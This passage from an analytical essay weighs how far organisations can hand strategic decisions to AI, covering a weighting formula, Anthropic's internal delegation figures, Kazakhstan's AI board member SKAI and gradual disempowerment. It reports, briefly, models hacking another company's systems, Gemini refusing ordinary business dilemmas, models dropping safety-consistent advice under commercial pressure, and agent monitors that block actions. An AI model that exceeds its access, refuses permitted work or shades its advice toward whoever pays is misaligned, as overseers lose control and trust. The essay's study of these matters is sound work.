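If the company had put the chance of weak demand at 20% and the AI reports 70%, the updated estimate is about 37%, so one alarming report shifts the company's estimate without replacing it.

The policy also takes account of the AI's past reliability and of a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

$$\mathrm{BaR}_t = H_t\,(1+D_t)\,C_t$$

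$H_t$ measures how uncertain the beliefs are, from 0 when they are certain to 1 when they make every condition equally likely. $D_t$ measures how far the beliefs have moved since the last period, and $C_t$ is the expected loss under them.

The policy then scores each weight on a short list and picks the one with the highest score. The score is the expected return minus penalties for operational risk, Belief-at-Risk, departure from the reference figure and the cost of extra review. It also counts the effect on later periods, since today's choice affects what the organisation learns. The policy multiplies the Belief-at-Risk penalty by $\alpha$, so doubt lowers the score only if the AI has some influence. The table applies a simplified version of this score to the machinery budget, with invented penalties and without operational risk, review costs or later periods.

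| Weight on the AI | Spending (£m) | Expected gain (£m) | Belief-at-Risk penalty | Departure penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 29.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 34.0 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 3.00 | 1.65 | 2.25 | −0.90 |

The weight of 0.3 wins. If Belief-at-Risk doubled, the AI would get no weight at all, and if it halved, 0.6 would win.

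The AI's stated confidence does not affect the weight unless it changes something else, such as the beliefs or the recommendation. This is sensible because a language model can express high confidence in any claim. But the probabilities can also be overconfident, and Belief-at-Risk handles that badly. Suppose weak demand would cost £10 million and strong demand nothing. A steady 50% belief in weak demand gives a Belief-at-Risk of 5. If the belief jumps to 99%, the measure falls to about 1.3 because $H_t$ is now close to zero, even though the expected loss has almost doubled. Only the policy's other penalties and the AI's track record could then hold the weight down.

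### How the policy performed

Dixon tested the policy on simulated investment portfolios with AI systems of different quality. The table gives average annual growth over 500 runs of each scenario.

| Simulated AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Mixture under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| "Perfect" | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

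The policy protected the portfolio well. With the fragile AI, it cut the average worst fall in value from about 35% to about 13%. But it also blocked most of what a good AI could have added.

In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, the policy came first in three of four scenarios. A rule that pulls decisions back towards the reference process did better when the AI was persistently poor. But Dixon scored every rule on a version of the objective that his policy is designed to maximise, which favours his policy. On returns relative to risk, the policy's average rank was third out of six, level with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

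In a replay with historical market data, the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76 as Dixon improved its evidence, as he intended. But the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was testing whether the weight responded to the evidence, but an organisation would also want the decisions to improve. None of these tests involved a strategic decision, either. A portfolio manager makes many small choices and soon sees the results of each.

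### Choices that cannot be blended

The formula works only if the set of options is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable options is also acceptable. Budgets normally qualify, since a company that can spend £25 million or £40 million can usually spend £29.5 million. Plant closures do not qualify. If the AI recommends closing North and the reference process recommends closing South, the company cannot carry out 30% of one closure and 70% of the other. Running both plants at reduced volume would lose the savings from closing either, and South is cheap to run only when it is nearly full.

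The company could instead follow the AI whenever $\alpha$ passes a threshold, say 0.5, and the reference process otherwise. This gives a definite answer but removes the hedge, because a small change in the evidence can switch the whole decision. The company could also draw lots and close North with a probability of 0.3. Over hundreds of decisions this would resemble blending, but the company is making this decision only once, and its chair would not want to explain a random choice to the workers.

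Blending the forecasts would be better. Suppose the AI estimates that closing North would save £6 million a year and closing South £4 million, while the company's engineers estimate £3 million and £4 million. If $\alpha$, the weight on the AI's estimates, is 0.3, the combined estimates are £3.9 million for North and £4 million for South, so closing South looks better. At 0.4, the estimate for North rises to £4.2 million and closing North looks better. The two options are equal at one third. If the company closed whichever plant had the higher estimate, whoever set the weight would have chosen the plant, perhaps without knowing it. The directors should therefore see both sets of forecasts and the weight at which the answer changes, and then decide for themselves.

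The manufacturer could also divide the decision into stages. It could spend six months teaching South's workers to make North's special part before closing anything. An AI system could manage this trial within a budget, while the board would still decide what to do afterwards.

### Tests for delegating

Advocates of bounded delegation usually ask whether the organisation can reverse the decision, how much it could lose, how soon it would learn of a mistake, and whether it can check the AI's record on similar cases. The following table gives rough answers to these questions for six decisions a manufacturer might face.

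| Decision | Can it reverse? | Largest loss | Feedback | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting prices within a band | Easily | Small, with a cap | Days or weeks | Many |
| Moving orders between plants | Easily at first | Small, if the board also caps the total | Weeks | Many |
| Releasing a capital budget in stages | Before each new stage | One stage | Months | Some |
| Entering a country through a pilot | Mostly | The pilot's budget | About a year | Few |
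| Buying a competitor | Rarely | The purchase price or more | Years | Few |
| Closing a plant | Hardly at all | Very large | Years, and never for the other plant | Almost none |

A whole strategic decision probably never passes all four tests. Strategic decisions are partly defined by being hard to reverse, so they fail the first test. The decisions that pass are the smaller ones within them, such as how quickly to release money that the board has already committed. Dividing a large decision into stages can let more of it pass, but this sometimes has drawbacks. For example, a cautious pilot in a new country may alert a competitor that then moves faster.

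Supporters may reply that the tests are unfair because executives' strategic skill is also very hard to validate. This weakens the fourth test as a reason to prefer executives. But a plant closure is still hard to undo, whoever decides on it, so the case remains for limiting what any person or AI can commit the organisation to alone.

### What the AI laboratories delegate

At least one AI company now delegates much of its own research to its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*,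 AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic made these measurements of its own work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

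METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on an outside assessment. It found that human researchers still controlled the process and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of that evidence.

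OpenAI also plans to automate research. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that could work as an AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target and doesn't show what OpenAI delegates to AI now.

Anthropic has delegated a great deal of research work while people remain in control of the process. Those people presumably still make the strategic choice of what to research. Much of the delegated work probably passes the four tests, since a programmer can undo a change to code and soon learn whether it works. The figures therefore support delegating research tasks within limits, but they provide very little evidence about whether an AI system could choose a laboratory's direction.

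They also show what supervision involves at this scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Monitoring software checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. The agents made more than a billion decisions in a month, too many for staff to approve one by one, so staff control depended heavily on the limits and the monitors. Such limits can fail. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some model training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

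### Mandates that widen unnoticed

Critics fear that an organisation will give AI a narrow mandate and find years later that it has become broad. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude leads grew more than twentyfold in six months, probably through many small choices about which tasks to hand over.

An organisation can also cross its own limits before it says so. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" how far its research had accelerated. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company appeared to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. Sam McCandlish,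 an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The settings of an adaptive policy carry the same danger. In the historical replay, the AI's average weight was 0.54 when Dixon set the penalty on Belief-at-Risk at 2.5, and 0.75 when he set it at 0.5. He regards the penalty as a convenient way for an organisation to express its appetite for risk. But a technician could change it quickly, and the board might never learn that the AI now had a much larger share of the decision.

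Managers' mandates widen too, and often leave less evidence. Software can log every commitment it makes and every time it consults someone, so the organisation can compare the log with the original permission. The measure of Trumpler and colleagues is useful for detecting a widening mandate, provided that somebody decides in advance what score will trigger a review and a person outside the team running the system checks the score. If the AI system in the earlier example began consulting on 5% of its tasks instead of 20%, its autonomy score would rise from 0.70 to about 0.78.

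The score would still miss small permitted decisions that add up, such as the monthly transfers of orders out of North. The manufacturer's board should therefore cap the share of North's orders that the system may move in a year. The board should keep control of that cap and of the highest weight the AI may have, and the mandate should expire unless the board votes to renew it. Directors might renew it without much thought, but they would decide once a year with the system's results in front of them, and the authority would return to them if they did nothing.

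## The view that AI should hold authority where it decides better

A mandate that expires returns authority to the directors, which helps only if they use it better than the AI system did. Some people doubt that they would, and think an organisation should give authority over a decision to whoever or whatever makes it best. In their view, reserving strategic decisions for people protects poor decisions as well as good ones. They can accept that no AI system should close a plant until someone has shown that it is better than executives at choosing which plants to close, but they object to a rule that would keep executives in charge even after that.

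### Executives' private interests

Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary manufacturer persuaded the board five years ago to spend £30 million on machines for the South plant. If he now follows an AI system's recommendation to close South, he must write off the machines and explain the mistake. He would lose nothing by closing North. He will probably look harder for faults in a recommendation to close South than in one to close North, even if he wants the best for the company.

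In economics, agency costs are what owners lose when managers pursue other interests. Acquisitions provide some of the clearest evidence of them. Jarrad Harford and Kai Li found in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance* (2007) that when a merger left the buyer's shareholders worse off, the buyer's chief executive still became richer about three-quarters of the time, largely because boards granted new shares and options after the deal.

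Loyalty to past choices can distort a decision even when the decision-maker has no money at stake. In Barry Staw's experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students chose which of two company divisions should get research money, learned how it had performed, and then divided a further $20 million. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited someone else's bad choice. Michael Weisbach (1995) similarly found that real companies were more likely to sell a failed acquisition when the chief executive changed.

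Executives are also short of time. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria (2018) tracked 27 chief executives, who worked about 62 hours a week and spent roughly a fifth of that on strategy.

An AI system has no bonus or reputation to defend. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that AI takes feelings and prejudice out of a discussion and can point out when a director is ignoring the evidence. The claim about prejudice is too strong, because a model can absorb bias from its training, but an AI system does not stand to earn more if the company grows.

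### When a human veto makes decisions worse

A requirement of human approval improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose an AI system's recommendations are right with probability $p$. Adopting a right one gains $G$, adopting a wrong one loses $L$, and rejecting either leaves things as they were. If the reviewer rejects a share $r_b$ of the wrong recommendations and a share $r_g$ of the right ones, the review changes the expected value of each decision by

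$$\Delta V = (1-p)\,r_b\,L - p\,r_g\,G$$

Suppose the AI's recommendations are right 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$), and that a right decision gains £10 million ($G$) and a wrong one loses £10 million ($L$). A board that rejects half of the wrong recommendations and a quarter of the right ones saves an average of £1 million per decision but forgoes £2 million, so the company would do better without the review. If a wrong decision costs £30 million, the same review saves £3 million and the company does better with it. The board has to be more discerning as the AI improves. At $p = 0.95$ with equal stakes, the review is worthwhile only if the board rejects wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate at which it rejects right ones.

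A conflict of interest worsens the ratio in the cases that matter to the executive. The manufacturer's chief executive may reject a sound proposal to close South and approve an unsound one to close North.

The calculation requires a value for $p$, which nobody has for plant closures. There is also a less drastic remedy for conflicts of interest. Companies often move a decision from an executive with a personal interest in it to directors without one, and the manufacturer could do that here. Supporters of AI authority can fairly reply that those directors still get most of their information from the executive. But that is at least as good a reason to give independent directors their own AI analysis as it is to give the AI the decision.

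### Voting, managing and owning

People who say AI should "run" organisations may mean any of three things, which differ mainly in how easily someone could take power back from the AI.

| Claim | At the manufacturer | Who could withdraw the power |
|---|---|---|
| AI may vote | The system has one vote on the board's choice of plant | Whoever elects the board |
| AI may manage | The system runs both plants towards a general goal and chooses which to close | The board |
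| AI may own or control a legal entity | The system directs a company that has no human owners | Nobody inside the company |

Several chief executives have endorsed something like the second claim. Sundar Pichai of Google told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's job may be one of the easier ones for AI to do one day. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. Sebastian Siemiatkowski of the payments firm Klarna wrote in January 2025 that AI could already do every job, including his own. All three know the work, but Pichai and Altman sell AI, and Siemiatkowski was presenting Klarna to investors as an AI-led company. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named an AI system, Tang Yu, as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, but it published little about what the system could decide on its own.

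The law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller discuss AI management more rigorously in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020). They expect AI to assist managers at first, and to lower agency costs as software takes over work from people with interests of their own. They envisage that some companies will later have no human managers, perhaps beginning with subsidiaries with one narrow purpose. Much of company law is now designed to restrain managers. In a self-driving company, it would have to address the goals people give the software, since a system told only to maximise profit might treat a fine as just another cost.

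Shawn Bayern, another law professor, has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow what the third claim proposes. A founder sets up a limited liability company, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever an AI system's output specifies, and then resigns as its only member. If the agreement remains in force, the company can hold property and sign contracts while the software determines what it does. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern replies that the agreement might exclude that rule, or that two such companies could own each other. Critics such as Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept this, and legislatures could change the law if they did. Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would especially appeal to criminals.

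The argument from executives' conflicts of interest best supports AI management, because it is about managers' private interests. It offers little support for giving an AI a single board vote, because conflicted directors can outvote it. It does not support AI ownership, because agency costs are losses to the people a manager is supposed to serve, and a company with no members has no such people.

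### SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

The best-documented case of an AI with a board vote is at Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which reported assets of about $88 billion at the end of 2025. The government is its sole shareholder. An aide to the president left the board on 25 September 2025. The next day the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev on 2 October. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) called it a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008 along with the fund's rules and other documents.

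SKAI's first meeting, in October, reviewed the fund's nine-month results. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that they would comfortably exceed the year's plan. The fund could have calculated the rise with a spreadsheet. Birchall reports that Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said SKAI had "voted on all the items".

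The fund counts SKAI as present at six of the seven board meetings held after its election, and gives only "objective reasons" for members' absences. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, told a government briefing on 6 January 2026 that each meeting had three to seven items and that SKAI gave its own conclusion on each. He said that SKAI, like the other members, had voted for practically all the items (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*).

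By then Kazakhstan's association of minority shareholders had asked the financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the regulator replied that only a natural person may be a director, even at a state-owned company. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. The fund had relied on a special law under which its shareholder elects the board. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, this provision determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible.

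According to the analysis, it is also unclear who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing, since directors may not delegate their functions. This matters in practice because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting. If a staff member fills in the form, a court might find that an unelected person had voted. Mondaq advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision.

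Despite this, SKAI stayed on the board in the following months. In May 2026 the stock exchange KASE announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board consisted of "eight people", a total that is correct only if SKAI is counted. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from the sustainability report of June 2026, lists SKAI as a member but not as one of the four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a chapter of the state railway's draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

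In November 2026 the authorities arrested Zhakupov and charged him with corruption, according to The Straits Times' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests*. The charges are unproven. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that on 1 December the government appointed Kassymbek to replace him as head of the fund, and that Tokayev criticised the fund's "ineffective boards" and ordered a reform plan within a month. Tokayev also told the new management that AI must not become a toy, according to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. None of these reports mentions SKAI. Neither does Kazpravda.kz's *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), an account of that autumn's board meeting, although the government had advertised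 SKAI's presence at the equivalent meeting a year earlier. By 1 December, therefore, no one had announced an end to SKAI's seat, but its last confirmed listing dates from the middle of the year.

### What a vote that never differs adds

The fund's board decides by simple majority. For most of the autumn of 2025, six people sat on it with SKAI. If everyone voted, SKAI's vote could change the result only if the other six split three to three. Ospanov described the board as nearly unanimous, so SKAI's vote probably never changed a result.

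A vote can still be a useful check if the voter would have objected to a bad proposal. SKAI's record provides little evidence that it would have. Six meetings with three to seven items each make 18 to 42 votes. Suppose SKAI voted on 30 proposals and backed them all. A reviewer who objects to one proposal in 20 would back all 30 about 21% of the time, and one who objects to one in 100 would do so about 74% of the time. The record is therefore somewhat more likely if SKAI approves everything, but it is also what one would expect if management brings only sound proposals to the board.

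SKAI's design is a further reason for caution, because a system that works from 17 years of a board's decisions may simply predict what that board would do, including its mistakes. The fund also uses the name SKAI for a wider set of assistants. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, these will cover procurement, finance, investments and other areas, and will merge into a single assistant. Zhakupov told the government that within two years AI would take part in 70% of management decisions (Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ*). If the same software helps to write a proposal and then votes on it, its vote does not give the board an independent opinion.

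The fund could test SKAI's independence without waiting for a disagreement. It could record SKAI's vote and reasons before the other members vote, so that SKAI couldn't copy them. Somebody outside management could submit old proposals that turned out badly, with names and dates changed, and count how many SKAI rejected. They could also submit one proposal twice, once as the chief executive's idea and once as a critic's. If SKAI backed only the first version, it would be following rank. A useful director should also change other people's minds occasionally, and the minutes could show whether SKAI's conclusions ever led the board to amend a proposal.

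### VITAL and Diella

VITAL, the algorithm at the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures, had less formal power than SKAI. Fergana's 2025 report that VITAL could vote on investments repeats the original publicity. VITAL could not have had a legal vote, because a director in Hong Kong must be a person or a company. The firm's co-founder Dmitry Kaminskiy later described it as an observer, but he also said that the firm would not invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it. If the firm kept to that, VITAL had an effective veto, which is more real authority than a seventh vote on a board that always agrees.

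Albania gave an AI a higher title than either company did. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a minister who would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella therefore received no legal powers, and at the end of 2025 it was still doing an assistant's work. Officials remained answerable for contracts. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. In October Rama announced 83 more assistants derived from Diella, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to take notes and suggest replies in debates.

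### Who gains the power

Many people object that an AI system has nothing to lose. A director who approves a ruinous acquisition may lose her post, her savings and her reputation, and that risk makes her careful. Supporters can reply that the manufacturer's chief executive also has a stake in the closure, and that it gives him a conflict of interest. Organisations often want a decision-maker with no interest in the outcome, for the same reason that judges stand aside from cases involving their own investments.

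The comparison with judges is incomplete, because a judge can still suffer for doing the job badly. Penalties give people a reason to take care before anyone has measured their performance, whereas an organisation can only correct or switch off an AI system after noticing its errors. Correction can work for pricing, where errors show up within weeks, but it is a poor substitute for penalties when the decision is whether to close a plant.

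A more serious objection is that the conflict of interest may move to whoever supplies or configures the system. The Kazakh media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would write SKAI's prompts and that the public would never learn how. A government ministry owns the underlying model, and one of the fund's companies, Kazakhtelecom, hosts it. The fund's rules bar members from voting where they have a conflict, so a Kazakhtelecom employee on the board would presumably have to step aside when the board discussed the company. It is unclear who would declare SKAI's connection to it.

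In Albania, the state agency that built Diella also ran its own tenders. In December 2025 its director was under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated alleged bid-rigging. The allegations do not concern Diella's output, but they show why software meant to prevent corruption needs independent control.

Private companies have the same problem. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, told Birchall about a chief executive who said, half joking, that he would "immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI" and who wanted to make his directors nervous. Directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, but a chief executive who replaced them with AI he had bought and configured would be choosing his own supervisors.

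Supporters reply that people can inspect and fix an AI system's configuration, whereas nobody can inspect an executive's motives. Shareholders could approve the system's objective, and an outside auditor could hold the prompts and log every change. That would be an advantage over a human manager, but only for the part of the system that the organisation controls. The vendor trains the underlying model, and if a thousand companies rent the same one, its biases affect them all, whereas a human executive's would affect only one company. The vendor also replaces its models regularly, so a company whose AI director ran on a rented model could get a different director overnight, with no election and perhaps without noticing.

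## The view that advice itself already steers

An AI system can steer a company's strategy even if it has no vote, no mandate and no power to act by default. People who hold this view would therefore restrict AI earlier than anyone else in this debate, at the stage of wording the question and choosing which options to cost. They argue that an AI system that does this work has real authority, even if the rules only allow it to advise.

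### How a menu decides

Suppose the imaginary manufacturer's directors, if they knew all their options, would most like to keep both plants and sell spare land at North. Their next choice would be short weeks at both plants, then closing South, then closing North. An AI report gives costs for only two options, closing North and carrying on as before, and carrying on would break the terms of the company's bank loan. The board votes freely and closes North, the option it would have liked least of the four. Everything in the report is true. The directors had the right to reject the recommendation, but rejecting it would have left them with something worse.

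Selective reporting can steer even a board that expects it. Park points to a result by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011). In an invented example, closing North is right in 3 of every 10 situations like the manufacturer's, and the directors will close it only if they think the chance that this is right is at least half. An adviser who wants closures writes an alarming report in all 3 of those situations and in 3 of the other 7. The directors know this, so when they read an alarming report they correctly put the chance at 3 in 6 and close the plant. As a result, they close it in 6 situations out of 10, twice as often as they should. This is the most that a calculating adviser could achieve, and an AI system may have no such aim. But a summary tool that overemphasised falling margins could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

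The mildest remedy is for each director to write down, before anyone opens an AI report, how she understands the question, which options she would consider and which she would provisionally choose. The system may then criticise her notes, estimate the cost of her options and add others. The company still gets the options that nobody had time to think of, and the directors can compare them with their own ideas.

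A stricter remedy is to keep AI out of some questions, such as what the company is for or whether it should abandon a town that depends on it. Park recommends something close to this, avoiding AI rankings of options where tests show that a model's recommendation is hard to change. A complete ban has greater drawbacks because the board loses the AI's analysis along with its framing, and such a ban is hard to enforce when so many directors already use general AI tools privately.

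### What a model will not recommend

A board that dislikes an AI system's menu could simply ask for a different one. Park's "behavioural feasible set" is an attempt to describe when that would fail. After a language model's initial training, vendors adjust it towards values such as safety and honesty, a process they call alignment. The feasible set is the range of recommendations that the model can realistically produce afterwards:

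$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \{\,p : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \le \kappa(x)\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $p_0$ gives the probabilities with which the model recommends each option when the question is neutral, and $p$ gives the probabilities under some other wording. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\kappa(x)$ is the furthest that the vendor's training lets it move. A company can shift $p$ within this limit with better prompts and more documents, but it cannot raise the limit without access to the model itself.

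With two options, the budget $\kappa$ needed to bring the model to an even split works out as

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{rev}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left[4p_0(1-p_0)\right]$$

where $p_0$ is now the probability of the option the model normally favours. If the model favours it 90% of the time, the required budget is 0.51. At 99% it is 1.61, and at 99.9% it is 2.76. So a strong default is much harder to overturn than a moderate one.

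Nobody outside the vendor can observe $\kappa$, so Park tested whether recommendations changed under pressure. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the values vendors say they train for and another that served the company's commercial interests. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it, or stop and find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model that normally favoured the value-consistent option chose it less than half the time under pressure.

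| Model | Dilemmas where it normally favoured the value-consistent option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Meta's Llama is useful here because outsiders can obtain it both with and without the later training, so the difference between the two versions comes from that training. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas. Neither of the commercial models, GPT and Claude, reversed on any question of physical safety or honesty. They differed most over harm to third parties, where GPT reversed in 7 of 9 cases and Claude in 1 of 9. A company choosing between the two vendors would also be choosing, probably without knowing it, how readily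 its adviser would put the company's interests ahead of outsiders'.

In a second experiment, both versions of Llama ranked five groups in eight decisions, including cost cuts and the relocation of a facility. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After alignment, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The weights remained almost as uneven, with their total distance from equal weighting falling from 0.316 to 0.300. Alignment therefore replaced one set of priorities with another, and neither was neutral.

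These results support the view less than the reversal rates suggest. The unaligned Llama chose between the options almost evenly. Even in the dilemmas where it favoured the value-consistent option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small push would take it below half. Its reversals could reflect flexibility, but they could also come from a weak model answering nearly at random. Park also used simple prompts and small models, so larger models that read a full set of board papers might respond more to good reasons. And a food executive who refused to ignore rising contamination, even when a rival was gaining on her, would look just as rigid in this test, though most people would say she had good judgement.

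The rigidity matters most when a company has a legitimate reason to depart from the default but the model keeps recommending the default. Park suspects that organisations will be drawn to AI for exactly these contested choices, because a system that rules out some options spares managers an argument. They might then get worse at settling such arguments themselves. Park has not modelled or tested this.

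### Conditions that drop out on the way up

Even a perfectly flexible model could leave a board badly informed, because conditions and doubts drop out of successive summaries, a process Hill describes as qualification attrition. This loss opens what he calls the formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds that a sound commitment needs and those that the people authorising it can find, understand and challenge.

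Careful people can still produce a large gap, as these invented numbers show. Suppose an analysis of the two plants carries three important conditions and passes through four summaries, each of which independently keeps each condition 90% of the time. The chance that all three conditions reach the board is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%. Two more summaries would reduce it to about 15%. Replacing some of the existing summaries with an AI system would raise it, so a company that lets its directors use one to question the original analysis directly might lose fewer conditions than it does now.

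Hill proposes that a challenge with independent grounds, such as what North's engineers know about the special part, preserves more than extra reports built on shared premises. He would not expect much from asking several AI systems for a second opinion if they all start from the same data and framing. He also does not think longer papers are the answer, because one page can be enough to state every condition that matters, and those conditions can get lost in a hundred pages.

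His paper is a conceptual synthesis, but he suggests how others could test its ideas. For instance, they could give executives the same analysis with and without its conditions, and compare AI summaries with human ones. He writes that if his concepts predict bad decisions no better than existing explanations do, they should count as a useful synthesis rather than a new theory.

### Algocracy and gradual disempowerment

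In *The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 philosophical paper about public bodies, John Danaher defines algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information for decisions, and so limit what the people inside it can do. Officials may still have the final say. Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on such algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces both participation and understanding.

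He illustrates the mechanism with Amazon's warehouses, where software stores each item wherever a shelf is free. The workers know this saves space, but they cannot find anything without the route the software gives them. A council could end up in a similar position with its libraries if the forecasts, options and rankings all came from systems that no official could follow. Its councillors would know the systems were meant to save money, but would have no way to work out a different answer.

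Danaher doubts that human review would be enough. The reviewers may be unable to interpret the system, and if only a few specialists can, power passes to them. He accepts that people already defer to experts in much of public life, but he regards this as a compromise that societies should improve on if they can. He also doesn't recommend simply dismantling the algorithms, since they may catch tax evaders that understaffed agencies miss, or treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. The argument is weaker for the manufacturer, because a company doesn't exercise a government's power to coerce people.

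The better-known warning for companies is that competition will erode human control even if nobody wants it to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI improves, companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that hand over more control. Companies that expect AI to take over a task will also stop training people to do it, which makes it harder to go back. They predict something similar in government, where politicians would formally decide but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

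The competitive argument is stronger for pricing or logistics than for strategy. A company gains little by deciding on a plant closure in an hour instead of a month, so one that left such decisions to people would fall behind only if AI made better ones. Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

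Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. That count would be useful, but it could easily miss the influence AI systems have through advice. A board that chose the better of two options listed by an AI system would probably report that humans made the decision. A more useful count would record who wrote the question and the list of options.

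### Similar advice to rival companies

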